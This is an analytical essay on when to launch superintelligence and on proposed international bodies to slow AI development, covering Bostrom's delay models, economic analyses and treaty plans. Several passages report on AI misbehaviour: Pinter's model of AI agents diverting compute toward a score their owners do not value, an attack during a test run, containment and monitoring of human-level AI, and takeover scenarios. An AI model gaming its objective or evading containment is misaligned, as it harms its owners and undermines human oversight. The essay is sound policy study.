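Bostrom's 97% risk figure compares launching now with never launching, but a government could also wait until the risk was lower. He counts only the interests of people alive today. He also treats the launch date as something a single decision-maker can choose, when in reality nobody has that control and attempts to change the date have side effects. He does not offer 97% as a risk that governments should accept, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

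He argues that refusing to launch is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering risky surgery and will die without it. He thinks this is a better analogy than Russian roulette, where a person who declines to play is safe.

### When to stop waiting

A patient who expects surgeons to improve may do best to postpone the operation. Bostrom's next model therefore lets safety research lower the risk over time. It needs four quantities:

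- *m*<sub>0</sub> is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch.
- *m*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, so a success is worth 1/*m*<sub>1</sub> years of life.
- *P* is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *k* is the rate at which safety research reduces *P*. After *t* years, a starting risk *P*<sub>0</sub> has fallen to *P*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*kt*</sup>.

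Suppose everyone waits one more year. Each person gets a year of ordinary life, and the launch becomes safer by *kP*, which is worth *kP*/*m*<sub>1</sub> years. But each person also has a chance *m*<sub>0</sub> of dying during that year and missing a launch worth (1 − *P*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> years. Waiting pays as long as

1 + *kP*/*m*<sub>1</sub> > *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *P*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

The two sides are equal when the risk has fallen to

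*P*\* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*)

Above *P*\* it is better to wait, and below it to launch. Getting there takes ln(*P*<sub>0</sub>/*P*\*)/*k* years.

This example uses *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 as before, and assumes for illustration that the risk starts at 40% and that *k* = 0.10. Then *P*\* is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%, and the best delay is about 7 years. At the start, waiting another year adds 57 expected years of life per person and takes away 21. After 7 years both figures are about 28, so further waiting no longer helps. About one in six of the people alive at the start will have died by then.

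The same inequality shows how much a year's delay must lower the risk to be worthwhile for people alive today. The reduction must be more than 1.4 percentage points when the risk is 40%, and 2.3 points, nearly half of the total, when the risk is 5%. More is needed at the lower risk because a launch is already likely to succeed, so people who die waiting lose more.

### If future generations count

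Now suppose the aim is to give humanity the best chance of surviving, whoever happens to be alive. Individual deaths drop out of the calculation and only extinction matters. In place of *m*<sub>0</sub> the formula needs the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity, written μ. If a successful launch removes that danger, the stopping point becomes

*P*\* = μ / (μ + *k*)

With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, *P*\* is about 1%. From a starting point of 40%, with *k* still at 0.10, the best delay is about 37 years.

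The next table applies both aims to the same example.

| Delay before launch | Risk at launch | Expected years left for a person alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 840 | 60% |
| 7 years | 19% | 948 | 80% |
| 14 years | 10% | 901 | 89% |
| 37 years | 1% | 574 | 95% |

A 37-year delay is the best of these for humanity's survival but the worst for people alive today, about 60% of whom would die before the launch. An immediate launch would be better for them, even with a 40% chance of extinction. But extending the delay from 7 to 14 years would reduce their expected years by only 5%, while raising humanity's chance of survival by 9 percentage points. Somebody who gave future generations even a modest weight would therefore wait well beyond 7 years.

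When safety research is slow, the best delay for people alive today differs even more from the best delay for humanity's survival. If *k* were only 0.01, people alive today would do best to launch at once, because they would be dying faster than the launch was getting safer. For humanity's survival, the best delay would be 148 years.

Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay can be best from the standpoint of all possible future people if it lowers the risk of extinction. For example, if humanity could flourish for a million years, a 37-year delay would forfeit 0.004% of that future, while one percentage point of extinction risk would forfeit 1%, the equivalent of 10,000 years. The 2026 paper leaves this perspective for later work.

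The background risk is as uncertain as the risk from AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites an estimate that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity in a century. A background risk of 10% a century would therefore have to come almost entirely from human technology, such as engineered viruses, against which a superintelligence might offer protection. McAleese guesses that launching a superintelligence in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk and that each year of alignment work removes about one percentage point. If so, humanity should wait for nearly 50 years unless other dangers add about a point of risk a year. People who cared only about those now alive should launch immediately, even at a 50% risk.

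These thresholds help show where people disagree about a modest slowdown. If safety research lowers the risk by about a tenth each year, waiting benefits people alive today only while the risk is above 19%, but it improves humanity's chance of survival while the risk is above 1%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%, between the two thresholds. For someone who accepts those estimates, the case for any delay depends on the benefit to future generations.

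The conclusion changes if safety research reduces risk faster. Gan assumes, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a year's pause could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. That corresponds to a *k* of 0.63, and at that rate waiting benefits people alive today on balance at any risk above 4%. Someone who thinks a year of safety work achieves that much can support a year's delay without appealing to the interests of future generations.

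### How the delay changes with the assumptions

Bostrom tabulates the best delay for people alive today under a wide range of assumptions. His formula gives these results:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
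| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

The longest delays occur when the risk is very high and research is slow but still useful. Fast research needs only a few years. If research achieves nothing, launching immediately is the best choice in the model even at a 95% risk, since that is below the 97% limit.

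The calculations so far give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year today. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. Discounting therefore greatly reduces the value of a 1,400-year life but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. In the example with a 40% starting risk, discounting lengthens the best delay from 7 years to 9.

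If life after the launch is also better than life now, discounting can have the opposite effect, because waiting postpones the better years. With the same 3% rate and life twice as good after the launch, the best delay falls to 4.5 years. If life after the launch is better still, the best delay is shorter, but it never falls below about 1.2 years in this example because people have to survive the launch to enjoy the better life.

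Most people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even with a small bonus for accepting. The models above treat that bet as fair. Bostrom corrects for this using health economics estimates of how much less people value each additional year, which raises the 4.5 years to about 6.5.

All these figures describe an average person. At a 40% risk, someone with 10 years to live would want to launch at once, and someone with 60 would want to wait about 11 years (with no discounting and no change in the quality of life). Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain most from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should wait less. He rejects the view that a life is more or less complete at 70, which would favour the young and a longer delay. He thinks people value late years less today mainly because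 of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might cure.

### A short pause near the end

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He models a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at a moderate rate, and very little after that.

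In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for between a few months and a few years before using the system widely. It is often also best to speed up beforehand, to reach the productive period sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In a further version, nobody knows the system's risk when it is finished, and developers learn about it from repeated tests. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. These tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help, because the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Unless the risk was high to begin with, this typically means launching within a year or two. This policy works only if somebody is willing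 and able to act on a bad result.

In Gan's model, an earlier pause was better, partly because AI already in use becomes more dangerous as it improves. Bostrom's models put the whole risk of an AI catastrophe at launch, so the finished system can't cause one while researchers study it. He does consider a doubling of ordinary death rates during this period, which shortens the best pause somewhat. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test run, so assuming that a system is safe until its release looks optimistic. To use a late pause, an oversight body would need authority over internal models as well as released ones.

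Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. An early pause might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when pausing would help more. A ban with an exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. Developers might move to less careful countries. Compute could build up during a pause, and existing AI would still pose a danger.

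The risk of a pause depends on who imposes it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for safety work, because the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But such leads currently last only a few months. A government or a treaty could secure more time, but he fears that the pause might then never end. When the launch date arrived, the people in charge would mostly be healthy, so they would prefer to wait a little longer. By the next date, other healthy people would have replaced them and would make the same choice. This worries him most where a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion, controls the timing.

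He is more favourable to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, possibly with inspectors to confirm that their biggest data centres are idle. The governments could still extend a fixed period repeatedly, but they would have to decide on each extension openly.

### Objections to Bostrom

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among his greatest influences but finds the paper abhorrent. His main objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom did so much to establish. He calls the paper's disclaimer about policy a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which an author makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is only that hurrying follows from a particular moral view.

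Bostrom responded to similar criticism in online discussions of the paper by saying that, all things considered, he does not endorse the view that only existing people matter. But he thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, so it is worth knowing what it implies. He also pointed out that governments come much closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but there is still a danger that politicians will quote the 97% without the other half of the analysis, which he has not written.

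Häggström had the opposite worry in 2016. Bostrom had claimed in an earlier paper that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth more than a hundred million lives, and Häggström wrote in a book that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking this literally. Together, the two papers show how extreme the results become when a single moral view decides everything.

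He next objects that the models measure years of life and their quality, and largely ignore what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families but argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people would hurry for their parents'. This argument leaves out any wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died. Bostrom has said that such a wish belongs in the separate analysis of future generations.

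Häggström also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take the risk of launching superintelligence. Bostrom's paper never discusses consent. A majority vote would be a much better basis for the decision than the judgement of a few companies, even though it could lead to a delay that some dying patients would not accept.

Other critics have questioned what counts as success and failure. Some outcomes may be worse than death, such as a few people using a superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. If a failure were as bad as a success is good, the 97% limit would fall to 49%, and the 7-year delay would double to about 14. The benefits might also go to only a few people. Bostrom notes that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The go/no-go rule would then allow killing 97% of people so that the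 other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Few people would accept that trade, which suggests that average life-years are too crude a measure for this decision.

Finally, medicine may advance without superintelligence. If ordinary research raised average remaining life to 100 years, the best delay in the same example would be about 16 years. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, and thinks specialised AI might bring about that progress.

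### What economists say about growth and extinction

Economists usually begin with consumption instead of lifespan, and most of them end up more cautious. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the next year, imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a fixed yearly chance of ending humanity. Society decides how long to run it. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

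value of a year of life / a year's consumption ≤ growth rate / yearly extinction risk

US policymakers value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, the threshold for this ratio is 10, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, they value survival more compared with further consumption, so the ratio rises. Society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches 10.

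In Jones's model, how long society should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. At a 1% risk of extinction each year, if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is one in three. If the benefit declines faster, as many economists assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. At a risk of 2% a year, society should never start. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Experts cannot tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk in reality, but in this model the difference can change the answer from 40 years of use to none.

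Jones finds a big exception when AI also makes people live longer. Large risks can then become acceptable, because extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra consumption. This exception explains most of the difference between these results and Bostrom's. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would quickly stop ageing has much less reason to accept a high risk for the sake of people alive today.

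A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), assumes that developers will build the technology and estimates how much society should spend to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than average yearly output per person. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within a decade, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%, but in a third of them it is zero, typically because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. If future people together count as much as everyone alive today, the 15.8% rises to 29.5%.

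By the same valuation, a life is worth about 180 years of average consumption. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 4.5%, the middle of Moll and Imas's baseline, a year's delay costs about 2.4% of output in every later year. If consumption falls by the same share, each person loses about one year's consumption over 40 years, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by roughly half a percentage point. If AI would raise growth to 10%, the delay has to lower that chance by about 1.6 points, and if the economy could double every year, by more than 10. These estimates leave out discounting and, more importantly, the patients who would die waiting, so the delay would have to lower the risk by more if AI would bring major cures.

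Growiec and Prettner (2026) are still more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which compares scenarios ranging from enormous wealth to human extinction after an AI takeover. A planner who wanted the best for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the extinction risk and, if some risk remained, might prefer never to build AI that can replace all human labour. This result reverses only if well-being can rise without limit as people get richer. If there is a limit, even enormous wealth adds only a finite amount of well-being, while extinction destroys all future well-being. Like Jones, they conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

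Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that growth can be safer than stagnation if dangerous technologies already exist. Growth brings protective technologies sooner, and it makes societies richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. For example, if a dangerous stage of development carries a risk of 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 10% if humanity takes a century to pass through it, and about 5% if it takes half as long. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety.

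This is a strong argument against halting technology in general, but a weaker one against slowing frontier AI. An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), covers a speed-up of all technology together, whereas an alignment body would slow only AI and let fields such as vaccines or pandemic monitoring advance. That version also makes exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk. Supporters of a slowdown believe AI fits the second exception, because a faster race leaves less time to find each model's faults.

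### Why competing firms may build too much

The calculations so far estimate which delay would be best for everyone, but companies choose the pace, and Bostrom's formula shows that a company may prefer to launch much sooner. Suppose a company believes it has a 30% chance each year of losing the race to a rival, and considers losing no better than a failed launch. Its stopping point is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%, so it would launch immediately at a 40% risk, even though its own staff would live longer on average if every company waited 7 years.

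In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a less dramatic version of this problem across a whole economy. Firms own computing capacity and let AI agents run it. The agents optimize partly for profit and partly for a score that their owners do not value, such as a test result achieved without solving the intended problem. They therefore divert some capacity from useful work to raising the score. A common loss that destroys part of the economy's output becomes more likely as the total diverted capacity grows.

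Competition restrains the agents to some extent. When they divert more, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which draws the agents back to it. But the risk of a common loss weakens this restraint, because a loss would reduce profits but not the score. The economy can then settle into a state with little diversion or one with a lot. In the high-diversion state, the expected loss itself discourages useful work.

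An owner who buys more capacity ignores three effects on everyone else:

- More diversion makes the common loss more likely.
- A higher risk of loss makes useful work less attractive to every firm's agents, so they divert still more.
- When all firms expand, wages rise, which also makes useful work less attractive.

Invented numbers can illustrate the first effect. A firm can earn an extra $1 million by adding capacity, which raises the chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.02 percentage points and so adds $2 million in expected damage. If 100 firms share that damage equally, the firm bears only $20,000 of it and goes ahead, although society can expect to lose $1 million on balance. In Pinter's model of an economy with a single industry, all three effects can lead firms to add too much capacity, and a small cut in capacity by every firm makes people better off.

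With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and people use them together. More AI capacity in the device industry produces more devices but also more diversion there. Software becomes scarce relative to devices, so its price rises, and useful work becomes more rewarding for the agents in software firms. In Pinter's example, the improvement in software outweighs the extra diversion in devices. The market has then built too little AI for devices, and a charge on capacity in that industry would make people worse off. The result doesn't reverse if customers can easily replace one product with the other.

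The model supports joint action but does not show that every limit on compute helps. In the model, requiring firms to spend more on checking their agents does not always make people better off, since wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable. It can help if all firms move some money from new capacity to checks at the same time, because this reduces diversion without sacrificing useful production. No single firm has enough reason to do this alone, because most of the safety benefit would go to others.

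Pinter could not measure how large these effects are, so he asked frontier AI models for plausible values. Their central estimates imply little diversion and little added danger for now, but their adverse scenarios imply much larger losses. He treats this as exploratory, and AI models' estimates of how often AI models misbehave are weak evidence either way.

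## What designs have been proposed for an international body?

A company or country that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. An international body would try to solve this by getting them to slow down together. The designs differ mainly in what members would do jointly. They could stop training stronger models, raise a shared limit on capabilities step by step, hold each other's regulators to a common standard, or build frontier AI in a single joint project. Researchers proposed all of these designs, and no government has adopted one.

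### A halt led by the United States and China

The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

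Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that any country could join. The two powers would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with power over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The council would be kept small so that few governments have to agree before a rule changes. Scher and colleagues want the agreement enforced everywhere because they estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone, before a Chinese company caught up. A deal that bound only the two powers might gain a couple of years.

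The agreement sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

- Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations are banned.
- Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need the coalition's approval, and inspectors monitor them.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

The ban starts at a tenth of the training computation at which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk. It would prohibit training another model with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but people could keep using existing models. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose low limits and expect negotiators to revise them.

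A second rule would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a monitored facility. The two rules work well together because a cluster of exactly 16 H100s, running at half its top speed, would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. A small company or a university could therefore do very little damage with the largest cluster it could run without monitoring.

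That protection weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, then in a little over four years a training run at the lower threshold would produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper threshold today. The unwatched cluster could then do in two weeks what now takes it four years. A single discovery can also cut the compute required sharply. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is credited with reducing it by a factor of seven, which is about two years' progress at that rate.

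The agreement would also ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, with exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for governments to interview them and rely on whistleblowers. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm in one would be a sign that somebody had broken the ban.

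Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Deciding which research to restrict would also be hard. An engineer who finds a cheaper way to train a model that reads hospital scans may also have found a cheaper way to train a chatbot.

Countries outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a member or an outsider worked towards superintelligence, the coalition would first try diplomacy and economic sanctions, and then governments could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare such action with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements, so they evidently do not rule out sabotage or force.

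The halt has no end date. The conditions for lifting it could include years of reliable problem-solving in alignment research, agreement among experts that the field's methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. World leaders could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues also foresee a worse ending, in which a government suspects a secret project elsewhere and considers abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence first.

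### What a treaty text might look like

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft treaty would give every member country one vote in a conference that sets policy and the budget. The conference would elect ten members of a 15-seat council for two-year terms. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, France and the UK.

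Most council decisions need a simple majority, including the decision to inspect a site that a country has not offered to show. No member has a veto, so the other members could outvote the United States and China on an inspection of their own data centres. This makes the council fairer to smaller countries than a two-member one, but much harder for the American and Chinese governments to accept.

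A developer planning a medium-sized run would send its training code to a new International Superintelligence Agency. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. It could also pause a run that showed worrying behaviour. The country concerned could appeal to the council against long delays.

The draft also accounts for improving algorithms, which make a fixed compute threshold lose two thirds of its strictness every year. If waiting would be dangerous, the agency's director could change the thresholds immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and the council would have only 24 hours to seek consensus before voting. That is unusually fast for a treaty body, but thresholds that weaken this quickly probably need a fast procedure.

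Leaving the treaty would not free a country to resume development. Under the first article, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop such work elsewhere. A country that withdrew would therefore hold chips it was no longer allowed to own. The annotations compare the danger of a non-member building a single superintelligence to that of a mass nuclear exchange, and call for the same response. Governments usually expect to be able to leave a treaty that no longer suits them, and many would hesitate to sign this one if leaving meant giving up their data centres or risking an attack.

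MIRI's agreement may also be becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues argue for acting early because limits on training will no longer be enough once existing models can cause catastrophic harm or do much of the work of AI research. The body would then also have to control how people run those models, which would require more intrusive inspection. In a July 2026 conference version of their paper, they still described the agreement as technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. But AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so an agreement that leaves existing models in use might need some of those extra controls from the start.

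### Plan A: a limit that rises

The AI Futures Project wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In its *Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Their companies continue to build stronger models under the deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a plan in which each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and every country could see what the others were doing. The deal would start with the two powers and eventually include every country that has a large AI programme or makes an important part of the chips. Most of these countries would get a share of the benefits but little say.

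Astral Codex Ten describes how the two governments would monitor each other's AI work. First they would take joint control of new chips by telling the few companies that design and make them to deliver only to licensed customers, with auditors from both sides in the factories. Then they would trace the chips already sold, using customer records and the size of the biggest data centres. Finally they would move nearly all of the chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could enter. Each government would then know about any large training run in the other country, except any that could be done on the small number of chips still hidden.

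Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train the models and sell access to them, up to a capability limit that applied in both countries. The two governments would raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at about the level of the best human experts while AI systems at that level worked on alignment. Guards, constant monitoring and restricted connections to the outside would contain the systems. Under the plan, this containment should work for AI at human level but not for a superintelligence. If alignment remained unsolved, the governments could keep the limit where it was indefinitely.

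Companies would also have to publish nearly all of their research, which the plan calls "total research transparency". In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo said this meant "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check a company's work. Customers' conversations would be treated separately. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the plan's rules get decided, because a risky new method would become public before anybody had built much on it. Openness would also help less advanced companies catch up. The authors want dozens of companies around the world at the frontier, since they fear a few executives or one president controlling the strongest AI almost as much as they fear losing control of it.

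The largest American developers would give up both their secrets and their lead. The AI Futures Project expects them to oppose the plan strongly.

### Destroying compute if the deal fails

Kokotajlo says that if the deal collapsed, developers might resume the race with ten or a hundred times the compute they had when they stopped. He therefore wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down, which would return both sides to roughly where they were before the deal.

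Each side could destroy the other's new data centres. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine in which neither side attacks because both would be ruined.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia treats both host countries as merely convenient locations. The Canadian government might well refuse to host Chinese buildings that its closest ally was planning to bomb in a crisis. Friedman also expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to bargain hard, because the world's chip makers depend on their factories or equipment. He adds that vulnerability does not necessarily make a relationship stable.

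His objection about third countries also applies to MIRI's agreement, because a two-member council would make rules that factories in Taiwan would have to follow. MIRI does at least expect that other countries would get security guarantees and access to AI, and that some of them would join the council.

If Plan A succeeds, people will give AI systems the final say over the most dangerous powers of government once they are very sure that the systems are aligned. Plan A tentatively puts this at around 2040. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a president would still make policy, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them without good reason. The human agreement could then lapse, because AI would prevent the dangers it was guarding against. This is a surprising end for a plan meant to keep AI under human control, and it makes the question of who decides that the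 systems are aligned enough about as important as any in the plan.

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Both figures are personal judgements.

### Should research be banned or published?

MIRI's agreement would stop people from looking for new algorithms, whereas Plan A would have companies publish them. Under Plan A, a secret project could therefore use every improvement the open projects found.

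Plan A accepts this because secret projects would have few chips. It also predicts that companies will spend less on finding better algorithms when rivals can copy the results immediately, and it recommends that governments steer companies towards progress from larger training runs, which inspectors can see. The prediction about spending is doubtful, because companies kept investing in algorithms after Google published the transformer in 2017, even though competitors were free to use it.

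Much depends on whether the next big advance will need a large data centre. If it will, a government that controls the chips can let people read about the method without much danger. But if somebody finds an algorithm that produces a superintelligence on a few hundred chips, Plan A would publish the method to the whole world. MIRI's ban would make that discovery less likely, but it would require policing what thousands of scientists think about at work, possibly for decades. Plan A needs to last only about ten years, and presents this as an advantage because any such agreement is expected to fall apart eventually.

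### How would the two powers settle a dispute?

Plan A describes a hypothetical dispute in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning new skills while customers used it. This would be very valuable, but safety tests done before release would no longer show what the model could do later. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining, threats and shouting, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Plan A predicts that most disputes would end this way, with a practice banned everywhere once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

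A critic on the forum LessWrong argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A is only half an agreement. Countries make agreements largely to limit how they fight over disagreements. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, are supposed to take complaints through a fixed procedure so that the stronger country does not simply win. Plan A details how each power could destroy the other's data centres, but apart from a phone call it offers almost nothing to try first.

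The critic thinks this would put governments off signing, because they would be accepting a definite new danger, that a rival could cripple their economy, to avoid an uncertain one. A country that relied less on AI chips than its rival might even start the destruction deliberately, because it would lose less. There would also be no alarm as clear as a missile launch on radar, since the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a report from experts who disagree. The critic doubts that the lack of a tie-breaking procedure is an oversight, because any procedure that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

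One of the plan's authors replied for the AI Futures Project that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well, but would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The author added that even with so little structure, open research and mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement on the present.

That may be true of open research, but mutual vulnerability creates a new way for a quarrel to end in disaster, and the reply does not explain why a government would accept that risk without a procedure. Kokotajlo gives a better answer in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox. He compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials from two hostile governments worked together constantly. Hundreds of people on each side would deal with problems long before they reached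 a president. But the wartime allies agreed on who the enemy was, whereas the two governments in the 2031 example disagree about whether there is any danger.

With only two parties, neither can outvote the other, so a lot depends on what companies may do while the governments disagree. In the example, no rule covers continual learning when the dispute begins, so the Chinese company could carry on until Xi gave way. A rule could instead forbid new methods until both governments had approved them. A deadlock would then keep a risky method forbidden, but either government could also block a rival's invention for commercial reasons and call it a safety concern.

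MIRI's agreement is mostly cautious by default, since large training runs stay illegal unless the council changes the limit. Its weakness is that the limit has to fall as algorithms improve. If the United States wanted to lower it and China refused, the old limit would stand and allow a more capable model each year. One way to avoid this would be to have a director like the one in the draft treaty, who could act alone for 30 days, with a majority vote to follow. The United States and China would first have to agree that someone else could overrule them.

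### Four institutions that support each other

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with national law and adds international bodies. Governments could adopt the proposal's four parts separately, but each later part can build on the one before it.

The first is domestic regulation that gets stricter as a developer uses more compute. A company would assess the risks of a large training run and get approval before starting it, data centres would report how customers used their chips, and a finished model would face another check before release. The second is an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would align national rules and monitor them. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Countries could import advanced chips only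 if the agency had certified their regulation. The fourth is a partnership in which the US government, its allies and private companies would jointly carry out frontier training runs.

Suppose Brazil wanted to build a data centre with 50,000 advanced chips. It would first pass a law on frontier AI and set up a regulator. The international agency would examine the regulator's work and issue a certificate, and American and Taiwanese companies could then deliver the chips. If the regulator later approved a reckless training run, the agency could withdraw the certificate and deliveries would stop. Nobody would have to threaten sanctions or an attack. But the 50,000 chips already in Brazil would keep working, so the penalty would mainly limit what the country could do a few years later.

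The chip agreement would work least well on China and the United States, the two countries leading the race, so it could keep new countries out without slowing either of them. China has its own chip designers and factories, and US export controls already limit what it can buy, so it has less to lose than Brazil. The United States is home to the leading chip designers, and it is difficult to imagine Taiwan refusing to supply them because an international agency had found fault with American law.

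The partnership might do more to control the pace of development, since it would bring the leading American developers into one organization. Its supporters say it would be more legitimate and secure than development by technology companies or a single state. The Chinese government would probably see it as an alliance to beat China, which might make it less willing to admit the agency's inspectors. The partnership could therefore weaken the agency, unless China were offered a share in the partnership or an equal project of its own.

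### One joint project, or many certified countries

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went much further in 2023, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Member countries would jointly support the consortium, keep it highly secure and share the benefits. They would forbid all other advanced AI development on their territory, but companies could still build specialised systems.

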